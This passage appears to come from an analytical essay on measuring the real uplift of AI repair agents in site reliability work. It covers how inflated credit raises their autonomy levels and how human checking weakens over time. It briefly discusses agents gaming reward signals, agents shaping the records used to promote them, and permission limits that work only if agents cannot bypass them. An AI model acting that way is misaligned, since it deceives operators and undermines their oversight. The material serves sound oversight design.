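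Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8, under a standard economic model. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as human-written code that does the same thing, the factor falls to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree.

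In a broader assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

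These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. They suggest that AI now speeds up technical work, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### When to trust an estimate without randomisation

Some questions can't be tested by experiment, because nobody can randomly assign AI to one copy of a company and withhold it from another. Experiments can also be too small or cover the wrong cases. Suppose an operator can randomise only 200 alerts, half with a restart and half without. If 80% of alerts clear with a restart and 73% without, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. An estimate from a large log that is biased by 3 points would be closer to the truth than the experiment's result about 60% of the time, but it is hard to know that the bias is only 3 points.

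The best reason to trust an estimate is knowing how the agent chose its actions. When Sawarni and colleagues randomised individual reviews, their model's estimates mostly agreed with direct tests of each policy. Deoxys learned from choices that Microsoft had not deliberately randomised, and its predictions about redeployment matched the later experiment poorly.

A long record of earlier outcomes also helps. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery players in Massachusetts that recorded six years of earnings before each win. Its placebo tests supported the assumption that winners of large and small prizes were otherwise comparable. For an agent, the equivalent would be a record of each service's error rate and recoveries over several months.

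Comparison cases should come from the same system as the treated cases and overlap with them. LaLonde's surveys met neither condition. Facebook's unexposed users came from the same audience as the exposed ones, yet the estimates were still poor, so a shared system is not enough if the log doesn't record why the agent acted.

An operator can run a placebo test on an agent's log by estimating the effect of restarts on error rates from an hour before the alert. A restart can't change earlier error rates, so any apparent effect means the restarted services were already different. Passing the test is encouraging, but it can't rule out a difference that appeared just before the agent acted.

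### Calibrating against a short experiment

A team can measure the bias of its own method by running one short experiment. Suppose it estimates from its log an uplift of 12 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The team then randomises 1,142 alerts evenly over five weeks and finds an uplift of 7 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The log estimate appears to be 5 points too high. If the log estimate rises to 15 points the following quarter, subtracting those 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 10.

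The correction is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 10 points, and the corrected estimate has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. The correction also assumes that the bias stays the same, which becomes less likely after a new version of the agent or a change in the mix of faults. Both estimates must cover the same kinds of alerts, and the team should choose its log method before seeing the experiment's result so that it doesn't pick one that happens to agree with the experiment.

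A team with many services can learn how the bias varies across them. Gordon and colleagues suggest running experiments on some advertising campaigns and using the results to predict the effects of others from easily collected measures. They report that simple counts, such as purchases after a person's last click on an ad, can help predict the true lift.

A company with 100 services could run short experiments on 20 of them and fit a line relating the measured uplift to the log estimate. If the line is

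uplift = 1 + 0.5 × log estimate,

a log estimate of 16 points for another service predicts a true uplift of 9. The company should choose the 20 at random, so that they represent the rest, and check the line's predictions on a few services that it did not use to fit it. If those predictions are poor, the remaining services need their own experiments.

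## How wrong credit distorts the trust an agent is given

Operators use an agent's results to set its autonomy level. Several published schemes raise that level when the agent succeeds often enough, so an agent can gain authority from recoveries it didn't cause. People may then check it less, which makes errors in its record harder to find.

### How a track record becomes authority

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a group of agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. One agent receives each incident and decides whether the system can handle it. Others plan the repair, carry it out and check that it worked. The system has five autonomy levels.

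| Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest actions for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3 | Act with no human involvement on approved kinds of incident |
| 4 | Also refine their own procedures based on outcomes |

To move up a level, the agents must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period. The measures are the share of incidents they resolve correctly without human help, the average time they take, the share of their actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often the system undoes their changes, and how often people override them. If failures in one category of incident exceed a limit, the system automatically lowers their level for that category.

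Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. None of the five metrics measures uplift, and Malik does not report how many of the incidents would have cleared on their own.

Counting unnecessary actions is a partial check. According to Malik, the agents acted when no action was needed in fewer than 5% of cases. Such a count would expose an agent that restarts healthy equipment, but it is less likely to expose a restart after a real fault that was about to clear on its own, because the log shows a fault, a repair and a recovery. In the thousand-alert example, 700 restarts are unnecessary in this way, and a reviewer who reads only the log might not identify any of them.

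*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes similar levels at Google. Google's AI Operator agent can repair minor incidents alone but needs approval for critical operations. To gain autonomy over a kind of incident, an agent must repeatedly choose the same repairs as those in a set of examples that human experts have verified. This is better evidence than a cleared alert, because it shows that the agent chooses what an expert would choose. But if engineers habitually restart services that would recover anyway, an agent can pass by copying the habit. Google did measure uplift for a less autonomous tool, which suggests likely causes to engineers. In an A/B test, it shortened the average time to mitigation by 10%.

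Microsoft's *Run Modes* advises customers of Azure SRE Agent to watch its proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the kinds they always approve. An engineer's approval shows that a restart looked reasonable, but not that the service needed it. The guide recommends human review for production incidents but lists autonomous operation as the default for incident response plans. The version on Microsoft's Learn site, *Run modes*, lists review as the default, so customers should check their own settings.

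If a response plan's success rate stays low on the agent's dashboard, Microsoft suggests adjusting the plan's instructions or raising its autonomy level. More autonomy could help if the agent proposes good repairs but waits too long for approval, but if the repairs are bad, more autonomy removes the person who was stopping them. The operator can't tell which is happening from the success rate alone, so they should first read the rejected proposals.

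### A trust score for the thousand alerts

A trust score summarises an agent's record in one number. One common version uses a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record so far. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, then after s successes and f failures

score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

standard deviation = √[score × (1 − score) / (s + f + 3)].

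*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta-distributed score to help decide what information an agent may act on. The score must pass a threshold, such as 0.98, before the agent gains trust. If the score started as above and every action counted equally, 49 actions without a violation would be enough. The score is based on whether the agent complied with policy. A checker can often judge that from the action itself, but can't tell from a cleared alert whether the agent cleared it.

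In the running example, 800 of 1,000 alerts clear after a restart. This gives the agent a score of 79.9%, and the success rate very probably lies between 77% and 82%. After a year of similar months, the margin would be less than 1 point either way. An agent that did nothing and still got credit for every recovery would score about 73%, with a margin almost as narrow.

The uplift is much less certain than the success rate after a restart. Withholding the restart from 344 of 3,440 alerts gives an estimated uplift of 7 points, plus or minus about 5, while the success rate on the same alerts has a margin of only 1.4 points. Estimating the uplift to within 1.4 points with a 10% holdout would take about three and a half years. A manager may prefer the trust score because it looks more reliable, but more data only make it a more precise measure of how often alerts clear.

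A high threshold can make the distortion worse. Suppose an operator grants autonomy for each kind of alert once its score passes 98%.

| Kind of alert | Clears without the agent | Clears with the agent | Uplift | Passes 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief network drop | 99% | 99% | 0 points | Yes, with enough alerts |
| Stuck process | 20% | 60% | 40 points | No |

The agent gains autonomy where it is useless but never where it helps most. It may make sense to keep a person involved when 40% of repairs fail, but the score doesn't measure what the agent contributes in either case.

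### Outcome bias

People who judge an agent without a formula also tend to show outcome bias, giving too much weight to how a decision turned out and too little to what the decision-maker knew. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Every participant read that the operation went ahead, but the researchers told about half of them that it succeeded and the rest that it failed.

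On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision at about 1.8 on average after a success and 0.7 after a failure. The bias appeared even among those who said outcomes should not affect such judgements, so telling managers to ignore results may not be enough to prevent this bias.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) studied how trust in an automated aid changes from one decision to the next. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen earlier. Each person chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. Participants then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

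| Person's first choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

People lost less trust in the aid after wrong advice when they ignored the advice and got the right answer. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so this is outcome bias. The first two rows are more encouraging, because people gave the aid more credit when it had corrected their mistake. Even so, advice that changed nothing raised trust almost two-thirds as much as advice that corrected a mistake.

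These people could see what the aid had changed because they had already given their own answers. An engineer watching an agent restart a service has no such comparison. Operators could create a rough one by asking engineers before some restarts whether they expect the alert to clear by itself. A holdout could then show how accurate those predictions are.

A person's own good choices can also improve their opinion of an agent. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, analysed experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to wear protective gear before entering a building. The robot's sensor readings and advice followed a script, so people working with the same version got different results only through their own choices. In the first experiment, people who chose correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more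 integrity, even after the researchers allowed for how often people followed its advice. The researchers found no significant link with ratings of the robot's ability, but only 78 people had answered all the questions about ability.

These were short tasks with simple aids, so the effects may be larger or smaller for engineers who work with an agent for months. The direction of the effects matters because people's beliefs about a system's accuracy affect whether they delegate decisions to it, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains.

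### How the error feeds on itself

An inflated record can affect which cases the agent gets next. In Malik's system, the first agent passes on only incidents it judges the others can handle, and the agents call a person when their confidence is low. This is sensible for safety, but it also raises the success rate by removing hard cases. In the earlier example of 500 spikes and 500 lasting failures, an agent that restarts services only for spikes succeeds 96% of the time and adds 25 recoveries. An agent that takes only the lasting failures succeeds 64% of the time and adds 45. If the operator promotes the first agent and sends it more spikes, its record will keep improving while the lasting failures, where an agent can add more recoveries, go elsewhere.

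Trust can also reduce the checking that would reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Part of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it sooner.

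Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It may also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks.

Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Reducing oversight can therefore be a reasonable response to a better agent. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded, so the evidence was not fully independent of the system being evaluated.

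A later experiment shows how weak step-by-step approval can be. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

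Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong, and that as its reviewer pays less attention, the share of proposals the reviewer corrects falls from 1.7% to 0.5%. The agent appears to have become more than three times as reliable, although it has not changed.

This can defeat a promotion rule based on corrections. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose raising an agent's level when its correction rate has fallen and is below a fixed limit, and a person authorises the change. If a validated measure of the quality of the agent's work is available, the agent must also pass a test on that measure. With a limit of 1%, the unchanged agent above would meet both conditions on corrections. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone inserts known errors to see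 whether the reviewer notices.

Seeded checks also make it possible to correct the observed error rate for errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches 5% of the inserted errors and corrects 0.5% of real proposals, the true error rate is about 0.5%/5%, or 10%. But if the 5% comes from only 100 inserted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The estimate also assumes that the inserted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

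Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, regardless of how long the session had lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This second comparison is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to use, possibly based on the task.

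Training can repeat the original mistake. Malik's system updates its written repair procedures using the outcomes of past repairs, and at level 4 the agents can refine their procedures themselves. If a procedure includes a useless restart that usually comes just before a recovery, each recovery seems to confirm that the restart works. Those recoveries then count as evidence both for keeping the procedure and for the agent's next promotion.

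The effect depends on what the training rewards. Using the four types of alert from the first example, we can compare four policies.

| Policy | Recoveries after a restart | Success rate when it acts | All alerts that clear | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after every alert | 800 | 80% | 800 | +70 |
| Restart only for alerts that need it | 100 | 100% | 830 | +100 |
| Restart only for alerts that would clear anyway | 700 | 100% | 730 | 0 |
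| Never restart | 0 | – | 730 | 0 |

An agent that is rewarded for every recovery after a restart will learn to restart everything, including the 30 services that restarts break. Rewarding its success rate gives the best policy the same score as a useless one. Rewarding the number of alerts that clear, whether or not the agent acted, ranks the policies correctly. The operator must define the eligible alerts independently of the agent and compare the policies under similar conditions.

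Another approach is to compare outcomes with and without each action during training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) does this for agents that can request information before acting. The method replays a complete training case with and without the request and gives credit only if the information changes later behaviour enough to justify the request. It relies on a simulated environment, so an operator would need a realistic copy of the service to train a repair agent this way.

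### When useful actions earn blame

Success counts can also undervalue an agent, because an outage it prevents never appears among the resolved incidents. If the agent moves customers off a failing server and briefly interrupts their connections, they may complain, and the record will then include the complaints but not the outage the move prevented.

Prevention can even lower the agent's success rate. In the earlier breakdown by cause, 300 of the 1,000 alerts came from memory leaks, and 255 of those cleared after a restart. If the agent repairs the faulty code and the leaks stop, 700 alerts remain, of which 545 clear. The success rate falls from 80% to 78%, although the number of alerts that fail to clear has fallen from 200 to 155.

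The agent also gets blamed for failures it did not cause. In the running example, 200 alerts fail to clear, but restarts caused only 30 of those failures. Human reactions may add to the imbalance, since wrong recommendations in the experiment by Yang and colleagues lowered trust about three times as much as correct ones raised it.

Automatic demotion can penalize an agent for bad luck. Suppose a system checks a new batch of 20 repairs each week and demotes the agent if more than 35% of them failed. An agent with a steady failure rate of 20% has about a 3% chance of demotion in any week but an 82% chance of at least one demotion in a year. A network outage could also cause several repairs to fail at once. Quick demotion is still reasonable where mistakes are dangerous, because waiting for certainty could do more harm than a few unnecessary demotions. But the operator should be equally ready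 to restore the agent's level after investigating.

Malik's criteria include how often the system undoes an agent's changes. This measure has a similar drawback, because an agent that tries a cautious repair, notices that it has failed and undoes it may look worse than one that leaves a harmful change in place. Operators can avoid discouraging such reversals by counting those that prevented harm separately from those that followed it.

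### Basing promotion on uplift

Frameworks such as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) define levels of autonomy, but Weber and Taneja point out that these frameworks do not specify what evidence should move an agent between levels. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets a separate level for each of an agent's skills, but it also does not specify how outcomes should change those levels.

One possible rule is to promote an agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its uplift is above a chosen minimum:

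estimated uplift − 1.96 × standard error > minimum.

With the 10% holdout, the lower end is about 7 − 5 = 2 points, so the agent passes if the minimum is zero and fails if the minimum is 5 points. The idle agent has no uplift, so it would pass a minimum of zero only by chance, about 2.5% of the time. An operator who tests 40 useless actions should expect one to pass. Operators should therefore confirm each promotion with new data.

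Under this rule, an agent with a true uplift of 7 points would need about 42,000 alerts to have an 80% chance of proving that its uplift exceeds 5. Rare incidents may never provide enough cases, even if the agent handles them well. The operator can combine similar services, but differences between them may then be lost in the average. For rare and severe incidents, keeping human approval may be better than lowering the standard of evidence.

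A positive average uplift can still include serious harm, so the operator also needs separate limits. The operator could set autonomy by type of service, letting the agent restart web servers on its own while an engineer handles databases, where restarts did more harm than good in the earlier example.

A clean safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Malik reports no critical incidents, but even zero failures in 1,000 independent actions is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. At 1,000 restarts a month, that could mean up to 36 serious failures a year. The operator can limit the damage in advance, for example by capping how many servers the agent may restart at once.

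Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that good performance should never raise such limits. In their model, the user sets a ceiling B on what the agent may affect. If the agent's results justify a proposed set of permissions P, it gets only those that are also in B:

active permissions = P ∩ B.

For example, B might allow the agent to restart services but not delete data. A year of successful restarts could let it restart more services without approval, as far as B allows, but only a new decision by the user could let it delete anything. The limit works only if the agent can't change or bypass the software that enforces it. Zhang and Zhang also suspend the agent's permissions if it changes in a way the user did not agree to, such as switching to an unapproved model, because its old record may no longer describe how it behaves.

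After promoting an agent, the operator can keep a small holdout to check whether the uplift lasts. Withholding the agent from 2% of 1,000 alerts a month would mean about 17 fewer recoveries a year if the uplift stayed at 7 points. After a year, the estimate would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. That is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the operator still needs alarms and demotion rules. But the holdout could reveal that an agent with a stable success rate had stopped helping because the service now recovers by itself.

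The random draw that decides which of the agent's actions to withhold could also choose some for careful review. *The Agentic Company OS* includes a level of autonomy at which the agent acts alone while people check a sample of its work. Reviewing a random sample measures how often the agent makes visible mistakes, but not what its actions change, which the operator can measure by withholding a random sample of them. An operator who only reviewed the work would give a high rating to an agent that made no visible mistakes but changed nothing.

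Someone other than the party that gets the credit should set the baseline. A company that sells an agent by the number of incidents it resolves has the same incentive to overcount as developers of forest carbon projects.

The agent can also influence the evidence. Zhang and Zhang warn that agents often produce the test results and task histories that people use to justify giving the agents more authority. In Malik's system, one agent verifies repairs and updates the incident record. This helps catch failed repairs quickly, but a promotion decision should also use measurements the agents can't alter, such as customers' failed requests. A separate program should choose the holdout cases, and the operator should fix the outcome window before seeing the results.

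### Reliability and reversibility

Some people will object that uplift is the wrong basis for autonomy, because knowing whether an action helps doesn't settle whether a person needs to approve it. An agent that restarts test servers may provide little uplift, but if its mistakes are rare and easy to undo, approving each restart wastes an engineer's time.

The objection is strong when the agent replaces human work. If engineers would have restarted the same services, the agent might clear no more alerts than they do and still save many hours. Its uplift over an engineer is then close to zero, but its uplift over leaving the alerts alone may be larger. If the restarts clear no more alerts than doing nothing would, the operator would save more by stopping them than by making them autonomous.

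Requiring approval may prevent little harm. Suppose an engineer spends three minutes on each of 1,000 restart requests a month, or 50 hours in total. In the running example, 30 of those restarts do harm. If the engineer stops the same share as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, approval prevents about four of them. The true number could be lower, because a harmful restart looks more ordinary than a clearly dangerous command. Spending those 50 hours on the causes of the alerts would probably help customers more.

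Reversibility is a good reason to treat actions differently. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends matching autonomy to how easily people can reverse an action, how much it could affect and what regulations apply. Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), people who tried an AI agent trusted it least, and most wanted to approve its actions, when it handled an email they could not take back. They trusted it most when it made a recommendation they could ignore.

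Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from agents using its models appeared irreversible. But even a small share can matter when agents take millions of actions, and it is not always obvious whether an action can be reversed. For example, an operator can start a service again after a failed restart but can't restore the customer connections that the restart dropped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

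Reliability and reversibility can therefore justify letting an agent act alone, but they don't show that its actions are worth taking. A large uplift doesn't justify autonomy either if one mistake could destroy a company's data. For routine actions, an operator can test the value of approval by sending a random half of the agent's proposals to an engineer and letting the rest go ahead. With about 570 alerts in each half, the comparison would have a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. That is enough to rule out a large loss from removing approval, but not to detect the four harmful restarts a month that the engineer might prevent.
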